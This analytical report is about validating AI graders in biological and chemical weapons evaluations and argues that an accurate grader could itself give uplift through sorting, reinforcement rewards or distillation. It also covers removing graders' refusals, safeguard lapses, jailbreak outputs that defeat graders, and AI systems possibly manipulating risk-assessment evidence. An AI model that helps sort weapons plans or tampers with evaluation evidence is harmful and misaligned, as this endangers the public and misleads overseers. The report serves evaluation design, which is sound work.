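
agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The expert and the grader agree on 81.5% of answers, the expert and the third rater on 71%, and the grader and the third rater on 77%. Testers can measure all three rates without an answer key.

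It helps to describe each rater by an edge over guessing, 2p − 1. The edge is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1),

so each agreement rate gives the product of two edges:

- expert × grader = 2 × 0.815 − 1 = 0.63
- expert × third rater = 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42
- grader × third rater = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54

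Multiplying the two products that involve the grader and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels the other raters' edges:

grader² = 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81.

The grader's edge is therefore 0.9, which means an accuracy of 95%. The expert's edge is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7, or 85% accuracy, and the third rater's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, or 80%. Including the third rater made it possible to show that the grader is better than the expert, even though the third rater is less accurate than both.

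A square root can also be negative. Edges of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.6 would produce the same agreement rates, but would mean that all three raters are usually wrong. To rule this out, testers must assume that at least one rater does better than guessing. That is easy to assume of an expert grading familiar material, but harder when no expert understands the work well.

Hui and Walter needed only two raters instead of three because they used two groups of people. The raters were two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group was 555 people from a school district, where the disease was rare, and the other was 1,322 people at a sanatorium, where it was common. In each group, the proportions of people with each combination of test results provide three independent figures. That makes six figures for six unknowns: each test's false positive rate, each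 test's false negative rate, and how common the disease is in each group.

They estimated, without using laboratory cultures, that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of tuberculosis cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study also included 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis who had taken both tests. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, which is close to the estimates.

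For AI grading, the two tests could be the expert and the grader, and the two groups could be answers from a weak model and answers from a strong one. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups, but a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the expert and the grader would both miss them more often.

### When raters share mistakes

Independent errors are the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the grader and the third rater are both language models that learned from much the same text. They are still right 95% and 80% of the time, but they are now wrong together on 25 answers in every 1,000 instead of 10. This raises their agreement from 77% to 80%, and the product of their edges from 0.54 to 0.60. The same algebra then gives

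grader² = 0.63 × 0.60 / 0.42 = 0.90,

which puts the grader's accuracy at about 97% and the expert's at about 83%. The grader's lead has grown from 10 points to 14 because it shares misconceptions with another model.

Shared mistakes can also make the grader look more accurate than the expert when it isn't. Suppose the grader and the expert are each right 85% of the time and the third rater 80%. If the grader and the third rater are both wrong on 60 answers in every 1,000, instead of the 30 expected if their mistakes were independent, they agree 77% of the time. The expert still agrees with the grader 74.5% of the time and with the third rater 71%. The algebra then gives an accuracy of about 90% for the grader and 81% for the expert. A company could therefore report in good faith that its grader had overtaken the experts when the third rater was just another model that made many of the same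 mistakes.

If the third rater is instead a second human expert who trained on the same textbooks, the bias favours the first expert. Differences in difficulty between answers can also bias the estimates, even when the raters have nothing in common. Suppose half the answers are so easy that all three raters always judge them correctly. On the hard half, the expert is right 70% of the time, the grader 90% and the third rater 60%. Their overall accuracies are still 85%, 95% and 80%, but the algebra now gives about 89%, 92% and 84%, which shrinks the grader's lead over the expert from 10 percentage points to about 3.

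Testers can't detect these distortions from the agreement rates, because all three rates are needed to estimate the three unknowns and none are left to test the assumptions. Allowing each rater different error rates on right and wrong answers doesn't help, since the full pattern of three raters' verdicts gives seven independent figures for seven unknowns. A fourth rater would give 15 figures for nine unknowns, so the extra figures could be used to test the assumptions. But if the extra raters are all language models, they may make the same mistakes.

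Hui and Walter think it is reasonable to assume two tests are independent when they have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests hardly meet this condition, and their results were convincing because of the laboratory cultures. For a grader of laboratory plans, the closest equivalent to a test with an unrelated basis would be a simulation or a physical measurement. Both are available for parts of some plans, but seldom for judging whether a whole plan would work.

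The method also works less well as experts approach their ceiling. With the original figures, about 470 answers are enough to measure the product of the expert's and the third rater's edges to within about a tenth of its value. If the expert were right only 55% of the time, that product would shrink from 0.42 to 0.06, and the same relative precision would take nearly 28,000 answers. At 50%, the expert's verdicts carry no information and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Comparing raters can therefore show that a grader is better than fairly good experts, but not that it is right about work on which experts can only guess.

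### What other checks without a key can show

Several newer methods also try to assess graders without simply trusting human marks, though they answer somewhat different questions.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers a statistical framework that treats each score as the result of several influences, such as who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. The framework estimates the size of each influence and the uncertainty of that estimate, so testers can separate random disagreement between people and AI graders from consistent bias. Known biases include a preference for longer answers and for answers from the grader's own model family, as the institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains. Evidence of family favouritism would also be a reason not to use a related model as the third rater.

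But a consistent difference between a grader and a person doesn't show which is right. In one of the framework's worked examples, which all use simulated data, a researcher finds that her AI grader gives lower scores than she does. Dubois and colleagues suggest that she could rewrite its instructions to encourage higher scores, or keep the grader as it is and remember that it is strict. If her own scores were too high, rewriting the instructions would make the grader less accurate.

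*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers questions with more than one reasonable rating, such as whether a comment is toxic. A gold label is a rating that testers treat as correct, and working without one in this sense is a different problem from showing that a grader is better than the experts who check it. The paper recommends letting raters choose every option they find reasonable instead of making them pick one. In a test with five commercial models as graders, the usual way of choosing a grader picked one that performed 34% worse than the one picked by the paper's method.

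This could improve some dangerous-capability tests, because two specialists may reasonably disagree about whether a model's help deserves a 2 or a 3 out of 4. But the question of whether a plan would work has one right answer, even if none of the raters knows it. Guerdan and colleagues also assume that all human raters make errors equally often, so their method isn't designed to find out whether one rater knows more than the rest.

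Testers can also check whether a grader contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions. It looked for preferences that changed when the two answers swapped places, and for circles in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Even the best graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

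A grader that contradicts itself must be wrong some of the time, so checking for contradictions can reveal a bad grader without any expert labels. Passing this check doesn't show that a grader is good, because one that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that consistent models also tended to do well on established tests of graders, but those tests cover work that people could already judge.

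All these methods avoid the need for answers whose quality is known from a source other than the raters. Most statistical corrections only assume they have such answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, for instance, estimates a grader's error rates from a small set of human labels that it treats as correct.

### Planting errors

Testers can be sure an error exists by planting it themselves. Someone who takes a working bread recipe and raises the oven temperature so that the loaf will burn knows the new recipe is faulty, whether or not any baker notices.

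Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this idea to test how well people supervise EduPanel, an AI grader that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

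The experts rejected 44% of the planted scores. They noticed too much praise (51%) more often than too much criticism (40%), and four-point errors (55%) more often than two-point errors (29%). They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right.

If 100 of 1,000 marks were wrong, experts with those rates would catch 44 of the wrong marks and miss 56. They would also reject 90 correct marks, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. Experts' approval of an AI grader's marks is therefore fairly weak evidence that the marks are correct.

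Experts could well catch a smaller share of errors in a dangerous-capability test. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video, and dropped those that required outside knowledge, which matter most near the expert ceiling. But their 12 experts were university-educated people who had taught, not leading specialists in the videos' subjects, and specialists would presumably catch more.

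The study also contains a small example of a grader catching a mistake that its checkers had missed. A video about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Dong and colleagues count at most 16 cases in which the AI may have seen something the experts overlooked. A single researcher who had read the AI's comments decided the correct scores, so some of these cases may reflect the AI's influence on that researcher. The DNA mistake doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because any biology textbook would settle it.

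Testers could compare a grader with experts directly by planting errors in the candidates' answers instead of in the grader's marks. They would then count how many errors the grader and the experts each found, and how often each objected to a sound answer. This test can measure performance above the expert ceiling because the person who planted an error knows about it even if no expert could find it. Testers should therefore keep the errors that experts miss, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues needed. If a grader found many of these errors without raising more false alarms than the experts, testers would have shown that it was better than the experts at finding that kind of error.

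Planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, so crude changes like those in the Durham study's false solutions would not be enough. A strong model's real mistakes are more likely to be plausible misjudgements about what will work in practice. Planting an error also requires an original known to be sound. Because the method tests only whether a grader can find flaws, it provides little evidence of whether the grader would recognise an unfamiliar plan that works.

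### Results that arrive after the grading

An experiment whose result the graders don't know is a better source of truth. The experts and the AI grader each commit to a verdict, and the result then shows who was right. Scoring them this way doesn't require trusting anyone's judgement, so the grader gets full credit when it is right and the experts are wrong.

OpenAI's Bio-Probe, with its 21 unpublished results, comes close to this. According to the passages Turner quotes, the academics ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not shared the results publicly, so a model could not have read them during training. The model answers with probabilities, which, unlike yes-or-no verdicts, distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

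Bio-Probe, however, tests the model as a forecaster, not a grader. To adapt it, OpenAI could show a grader predictions about the experiments made by people or other models and ask which were sound. OpenAI would also need experts to judge the same predictions without knowing the results. Using measured results would also avoid the problem of noisy human marks found in the Durham study.

The larger obstacle is the number of results needed. If the expert who is right 85% of the time and the grader who is right 95% of the time were tested on 21 yes-or-no results, the grader would get about two more right on average. But about one time in five, it would do no better than the expert, purely by chance. Testers would need roughly 140 results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and each result might take weeks of laboratory work.

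Some qualities also can't be checked against a later result. In EUREKA-Bench, another OpenAI test that Turner quotes, a model has to invent new prediction methods in computational biology. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen, but grades its novelty separately. A dangerous-capability assessment has to cover both, because a plan can be original without being workable, or the reverse.

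For weapons-relevant work, testers would have to establish the grader's record on harmless experiments and assume that it carries over. That assumption may not hold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) found that graders which had agreed closely with people on ordinary answers often fell to near chance on answers produced by deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Its sample included only answers that another automatic grader had flagged, which probably made the task harder, and its human labels recorded whether a model had complied, not whether the content would work. Even so, it shows that a grader's good record on one kind of answer doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

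### How thermometers came to overrule the hand

Instruments have sometimes become more reliable than the human judgments first used to check them. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how this happened with thermometers. People originally had only their own sense of hot and cold. They trusted early thermometers because the readings broadly matched what they felt, and they would have rejected one that gave a higher reading for snow than for a fire. Later, people came to trust thermometers over their own sensations when the two conflicted.

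A well-known demonstration shows why this was reasonable. Someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives a single reading. Because the two sensations contradict each other, the person can tell that something is wrong with them without trusting the thermometer. Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for the general process in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

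If this could happen with temperature, it could in principle happen with grading. AI graders already meet the first condition, since they broadly agree with experts on answers that experts find easy. Experts also contradict themselves and one another, which gives some reason to let a more consistent grader correct them. But weapons-relevant work lacks several other things that helped thermometers.

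Anyone could check a thermometer against fixed points, the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water, although Chang recounts how much work it took to make the boiling point reliable. Grading has equivalents in mathematics and software, where a proof or a program can be checked. For weapons, testers can build plans they know will fail, but they have no stock of novel plans they know will work.

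Scientists could also compare thermometers that worked in different ways, using mercury, alcohol or air. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested which type gave the most consistent readings when he varied its construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers still agreed closely, so he preferred air. The consistency checks by Feng and colleagues resemble Regnault's, but they compare a grader with itself. Comparing several graders is closer to his test, although models with similar training data may share errors, like thermometers made from the same batch of glass.

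Mercury thermometers don't work where mercury freezes or boils, so scientists extended the temperature scale with other instruments. They checked these against mercury thermometers over the range that both could measure, then looked for agreement among different methods beyond it. Testers could copy the first step by checking a grader on harmless work that resembles weapons-relevant work as closely as safety allows. They can't copy the second, because they have no independent method to compare the grader with beyond that range.

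Finally, mercury expands with heat regardless of how warm anyone feels, but AI graders are less independent of human judgment. They learn largely from human writing, and developers often adjust them until their marks match an expert's. If instrument makers had redrawn the scale whenever a customer thought a reading was wrong, the thermometer could never have corrected anyone. Testers who want to know whether a grader has become better than their experts therefore need to record where its marks differ from the experts' before they adjust it, and to settle as many of those differences as they can by experiment.

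## Whether a grader of weapons-relevant help is itself a hazard

Suppose testers succeed, and end up with an AI grader that reliably tells workable plans from unworkable ones. They would value it because few specialists can make such judgements. A group trying to build a weapon would value it for the same reason, and it might help them even if it never wrote a word of a plan. The argument runs as follows:

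1. A grader that scores weapons-relevant work accurately can tell which attempts would succeed.
2. Anyone who can query the grader can have it score many attempts and keep the best.
3. People who keep the best attempts succeed more often than people who choose blindly.
4. Access to the scores is therefore uplift, meaning an improvement in someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with the other resources they have.

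The first premise holds only for graders that score whether something would work. Others score things like whether a model complied with a harmful request, which they can do perfectly without being able to assess whether the content would work.

### What sorting is worth

Suppose the baker wants a recipe for baking with a newly bred grain at high altitude, and a language model writes 1,000, of which 5% would work. If the recipes differ enough for each to count as a separate try, any 100 of them have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that works. The baker's problem is finding one, which takes about 20 bakes on average when picking at random.

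A grader that is right 90% of the time, on working and failing recipes alike, approves 45 of the 50 that work and 95 of the 950 that don't. Of the 140 approved recipes, 45 work (32%), so the baker needs about three bakes instead of 20.

The same calculation gives these results for other graders, and for a harder problem on which only one recipe in 1,000 works:

| Grader is right | Approved recipes that work, if 5% of all recipes do | Average bakes needed | Approved recipes that work, if 0.1% of all recipes do |
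|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 5% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 60% of the time | 7% | 14 | 0.15% |
| 75% | 14% | 7 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 84% | 1.2 | 9% |

A mediocre grader helps little. On the harder problem, even the 90% grader improves the odds about ninefold, but more than 99 of every 100 recipes it approves still fail. More original work is likely to start with a smaller share of working recipes, so the grader has to be more accurate before its approval means much.

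The attempts also have to differ from one another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 kept converging on the same design however its testers prompted it. If the 1,000 recipes are one recipe in different words, they will probably all work or all fail, so sorting them achieves almost nothing.

The scores' usefulness to an attacker also depends on how much time, material and risk a real trial involves. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target in seconds, so the script that marks the exercise offers nothing extra. A biological experiment can take weeks, use scarce materials and attract attention, so a grader that cuts the number of trials from 20 to three saves far more there.

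### Scores as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. An AI grader can supply the scores. This training changes what the model writes, whereas sorting its answers only selects from what it already writes.

In the simplest version, the baker trains the model to imitate the 140 approved recipes. If it imitates them perfectly, 32% of its next recipes will work instead of 5%. Another round of grading would raise the share among the approved ones to 81% if the grader's mistakes on the new batch were unrelated to its earlier ones, but they probably wouldn't be. If the grader passed the 95 bad recipes because it overlooks one particular fault, the trained model would write more recipes with that fault, the grader would pass them again, and the share would stay at 32%.

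So training exposes a grader's blind spots more than sorting does, and only a very good grader would make a useful reward for this purpose. The group would also need a model it could modify, and some capable ones are free to download, including the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI tested with an AI grader.

Drug discovery offers a documented precedent in which a score meant to avoid harm was used to seek it. In 2022, researchers at a small company described an experiment they ran after a security conference asked them how someone could misuse their technology. Their software proposed new molecules as possible medicines, using a model that predicted toxicity to avoid harmful ones. For the experiment, the researchers had the software seek predicted toxicity instead. Within hours, it proposed thousands of molecules that the model rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons that were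 not in the training data.

The toxicity model only scored molecules, and its purpose had been to keep people safe. Known weapons reappeared in the results, which suggests that the scores carried real information about danger. But the researchers made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many of the new predictions were right. Toxicity is also a single property, and predicting it is much easier than judging a plan with dozens of steps.

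A grader of weapons-relevant help would in one respect be easier to misuse than the company's score, because it already gives its highest marks to the most dangerous answers. The company's researchers had to reverse what their score rewarded.

Somebody could also use the marks to copy the grader through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A large collection of marked answers would be suitable training data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, records one case of illicit distillation involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. As far as the report indicates, the case did not involve a grader, but it shows that people try to copy strong models.

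### The link to CB-2

In April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the CB-2 threshold because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and "hypothesis triage". Hypothesis triage is a form of grading, in which promising ideas are sorted from unpromising ones. Expert testers also found that the model tended to choose complicated approaches over simpler, practical ones, and that it stated speculative steps as confidently as established ones.

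A model that could grade plans reliably would have largely overcome the poor judgement and overconfidence that helped keep Mythos 5.1 below the threshold in September. It could presumably catch many of its own mistakes too, so it would mainly lack original ideas.

Other people or models could supply ideas for a grader to assess. The work CB-2 covers includes verification and validation, so the specialist the model would replace must rule out bad approaches as well as propose good ones. If a team already had plenty of proposals, a grader might do most of the remaining work. Anthropic defines the threshold for a single model, but a grader and a candidate model could together provide help that neither provides alone.

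Whether a grader crosses the threshold also depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic changed this year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. An accurate grader would very likely have met the old standard. It could help a great deal without meeting the new one, because a team might use it every day and still need its specialist. Anthropic changed the wording because, as it acknowledged in April, a very literal reading of the old version would already cover many models.

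The margin may not be wide. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. By the company's account, judging plans was still one of the model's weak points.

Current models would grade the hardest tests poorly, and the same weakness limits how dangerous they would be as graders. But demand for better graders is growing. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment that agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, warns that evaluations needing expert judgement may become impractical as models advance. It urges developers and third parties to build automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm. Such a test needs a grader that knows what would get past the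 bottleneck, unless software or a measurement can mark it without the grader's judgement.

### Where the argument fails

A sceptic can reply that the candidate model may already contain whatever knowledge the grader has. This is right if the grader is the same model with the same tools, because a user could ask the candidate to rate its own attempts. It is also right if the grader is weaker than models anyone can use. A second model that only repeats the first one's judgement, errors included, does not change the share of sound attempts.

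The reply fails when the grader has something extra, such as unpublished laboratory results or training on specialists' marks, or when the public can't access the candidate's knowledge. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A grader built on the same model would have to read and assess biology answers, so outsiders who could query it might recover some of the blocked information.

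Another objection is that a grader with a detailed rubric adds little beyond the rubric. There is good evidence for this, at least for exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, small models given the rubric awarded the same marks as the most expensive ones. The objection therefore holds for a modest model that follows a list of points, and someone who stole that model without the list would gain very little. But it doesn't hold for a strong model that uses its own knowledge to fill gaps in the rubric, which graders must do to recognise a valid approach that the rubric's author never considered.

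Someone with a single plan also can't learn from a low score what to fix, only that the plan should be abandoned or restarted. Someone who can submit many versions can learn more by comparing their scores. Suppose a baker's recipe involves 20 yes-or-no choices and works only if all 20 are right. If an accurate grader reports how many are right, the baker can change one choice at a time and have the full recipe after at most 21 queries. If it reports only a pass or a fail, the baker has 1,048,576 possible combinations and no hint about which to try next. Real plans don't divide so neatly, and a grader that is sometimes wrong would mislead the baker, but the level of detail in the score clearly makes a large difference.

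The objection is therefore strong for a published average, since a score of 61% doesn't reveal which of the model's answers were right. It is fairly strong for occasional pass-or-fail marks but weak for detailed marks on unlimited queries. It doesn't apply to graders that write out their reasons before giving a mark, as many do.

Materials and hands-on skill are the most serious obstacle. In the trial at Active Site, novices with AI models did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Anthropic, which had biologists write out a full laboratory procedure in its virology exercise, says that even a procedure with a perfect score would leave a significant gap between the document and its execution.

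Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but chemistry requires different skills from biology, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

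Even a large obstacle doesn't cancel the effect of sorting. Suppose a team can carry out only one sound plan in ten. If it chooses blindly when 5% of plans are sound, it succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it chooses from plans that the 90% grader approved, it succeeds 3.2% of the time, about six times as often. A novice who can't carry out any plan gains nothing from the grader, so the objection holds in that case. It is weakest for the well-resourced teams that CB-2 concerns, because they may already have laboratories and trained staff and lack only the rare specialist.

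There is evidence that such teams exist. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that in September the company disclosed disrupting five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic linked significant dual-use research to state actors who routinely evade its access controls, though it did not take these cases as a sign of imminent attacks.

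A capable team with its own specialists would gain less from a grader, because they would often already know what was in its feedback. A team skilled enough to carry out a plan but not quite expert enough to choose one would probably gain the most.

### Knowledge, rubrics and missing refusals

The hazards in a grading system include the grader's knowledge, the rubric and reference answers, and the removal of refusals. A system can have any one of these without the others.

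When a grader can judge feasibility without an answer key, its knowledge is a hazard. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who obtained the weights would have it permanently. Deleting the rubric or limiting the length of the grader's replies would not remove it.

A rubric can be dangerous in itself, whatever model uses it. For the virology exercise, Anthropic used a 96-point rubric that included the 18 fatal errors. To write one, experts have to collect the common mistakes and state what a correct answer contains. That exercise covered a known, published procedure, so a patient reader could presumably have found much of the material elsewhere, though scattered among errors and irrelevant detail. Reference answers about a novel threat might exist nowhere else, and they would be far easier to steal than a leading model because they are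 small enough to email.

A grader that refuses to read a dangerous answer can't mark it, so testers may remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Unless something else restricts it, the model will then also answer questions and write plans on any subject it knows about. This hazard depends on what the model can produce, so even a model that grades poorly can pose it.

Removing a grader's refusals may also make its marks less reliable. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 mostly in a "helpful-only" version and notes that this version may have been more overconfident and more prone to guessing than the ordinary model. It still refused a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks. If a grader behaved the same way, testers would take on the extra risk and still get some unreliable or missing marks.

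Companies can also lose track of where their safeguards are off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. A news item on Webull, an investment platform, describes what appears to be the same lapse and says the company fixed the problem, found no evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. None of this involved graders, but it suggests that staff could overlook an internal grading tool with its safeguards off, especially if they thought of it as a measuring instrument.

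The pipeline OpenAI used in 2025 combined a detailed rubric with a grader that no longer refused harmful requests. The grader's own knowledge probably added little to the hazard, since o1-preview was already an old model. A test marked against measured results, like Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task, doesn't need a grader that is knowledgeable or has its refusals removed, and only its data is sensitive. A leading model that graded original plans without a key would have no rubric to steal, but it could identify which plans were likely to work. If testers had removed its refusals, anyone who gained access to the model could get that information from it.

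## What assessing the grader would involve

A grader needs its own assessment when someone who got hold of it would gain something that no earlier assessment covered. That could be better judgement, a detailed rubric or a version of a model that no longer refuses.

The usual tests don't measure this gain well because they mostly measure what a model can produce, while a grader helps an attacker sort what has been produced. A more direct test would give two groups of bakers the same 50 recipes, all from one language model, and give one group the grader's scores as well. Each baker would then pick a recipe and bake it. The difference between the groups' success rates would measure how much the grader adds, which an assessment of the recipe-writing model alone would miss. For weapons-relevant work, testers would have to run the comparison on harmless laboratory tasks.

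### Which graders an earlier assessment covers

When a candidate model grades its own answers, the company's existing assessment of that model also covers the grader, provided it tests judging answers as well as producing them and uses the same version with the same tools. Versions can differ a great deal. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. With the blocking classifiers off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA-synthesis screening, while an updated variant refused all of them. Findings about what the model knows probably carry over between such variants, unlike findings about what a user can get out of it.

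An older released model is the easiest case. The company assessed it before release, and outsiders have had months to find out what it can do. If anyone can download the model, keeping the grader secure protects only the rubric. A short extra check is still worthwhile if the testers have removed the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, because the public never had that version.

By the reasoning of Dorner and colleagues, an unreleased model stronger than the candidate could save the most expert labels, but it may not have been fully assessed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model called Model 2. The Next Web reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests. Neither article mentions Anthropic using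 Model 2 as a grader, but a company would need to assess such a model before using it as one.

A general capability score wouldn't be enough to assess the grader. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's overall index, yet it scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Similarly, one model could be much better than another at judging laboratory plans while scoring only slightly higher overall.

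A model trained to grade may need its own assessment even if the company assessed the model it started from. Training on thousands of specialists' marks could teach it what specialists notice, including things they rarely write down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but a small training run on an older model might not count as frontier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, and a small grader could also fall below those.

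If the training only taught the model to apply a rubric consistently, it should perform about the same as the original model on a sorting task, and testers could end the assessment there.

### Rules for models that stay inside a company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires the company's Risk Reports to cover every publicly deployed model. They must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. The requirement doesn't apply to an internal model that poses only biological risk, so Anthropic could leave out a grader whose only danger was its ability to judge weapons plans.

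Anthropic can include more than the policy requires. It did so in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, by considering all its models, including those it ran only internally.

Other parts of the policy are more relevant to graders. At both weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that theft of a model's weights wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This applies to an internal grader as much as to a public product. At a separate threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence in a risk assessment. A grader with its refusals removed is one of these internal tools, and its marks are evidence that an AI system could have manipulated. But these are recommendations for the whole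 industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this framework.

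OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during research. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards, tests its alignment, and adds classifiers against biological misuse, with the same setup it uses for the public.

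These rules are an awkward fit for a biological grader. If it stays in the isolated research environment, it is strictly contained but never goes through the review that comes before staff use. If it moves to ordinary staff use, the classifiers may block the answers it is supposed to grade. OpenAI would then have to exempt the grader from them, and the exemption would need its own review.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how signatories can comply. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October by the research organisation GovAI, makes nine recommendations on applying these rules to biology. It finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks, and that they have concentrated on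 standard external deployment, with less consistent attention to other settings that could change a model's risk. The main example is trusted access, in which a company gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions, and GovAI's first priority is to evaluate the risks of such programmes. An outside tester's use of a grader that does not refuse requests raises much the same problem.

Graders don't appear in Anthropic's thresholds or its rules on the scope of Risk Reports, in the Japanese account of OpenAI's stages, or in GovAI's summary of its recommendations. Any of these could cover a grader that is dangerous for some other reason, but none makes grading itself a reason to assess a model.

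### How one access route escaped review

The 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters show how easily a company can miss access that doesn't run through its public product. The Next Web reports that the lapse lasted from the introduction of the filters in May 2025 until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. It affected all traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that CB-1 concerns.

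A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic published its first Risk Report while both were off, and later acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and look for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

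Sonnet 5 acted much like an AI grader when it searched the transcripts, although the disclosure was not about AI graders. Staff followed up only on what Sonnet 5 flagged, so the reassuring result depends partly on how well the model recognised harmful biology. Another reason Anthropic gives for thinking the real-world risk was very low is that most of the conversations were short.

A refusal-free grader could go unreviewed in the same way, so an assessment should start by listing everywhere the grader runs and everyone who can query it, including contractors and outside testers.

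### Who grades the test of the grader

Specialists can't reliably check a grader that judges plans better than they do. A stronger grader could check it, but then someone has to check the stronger grader.

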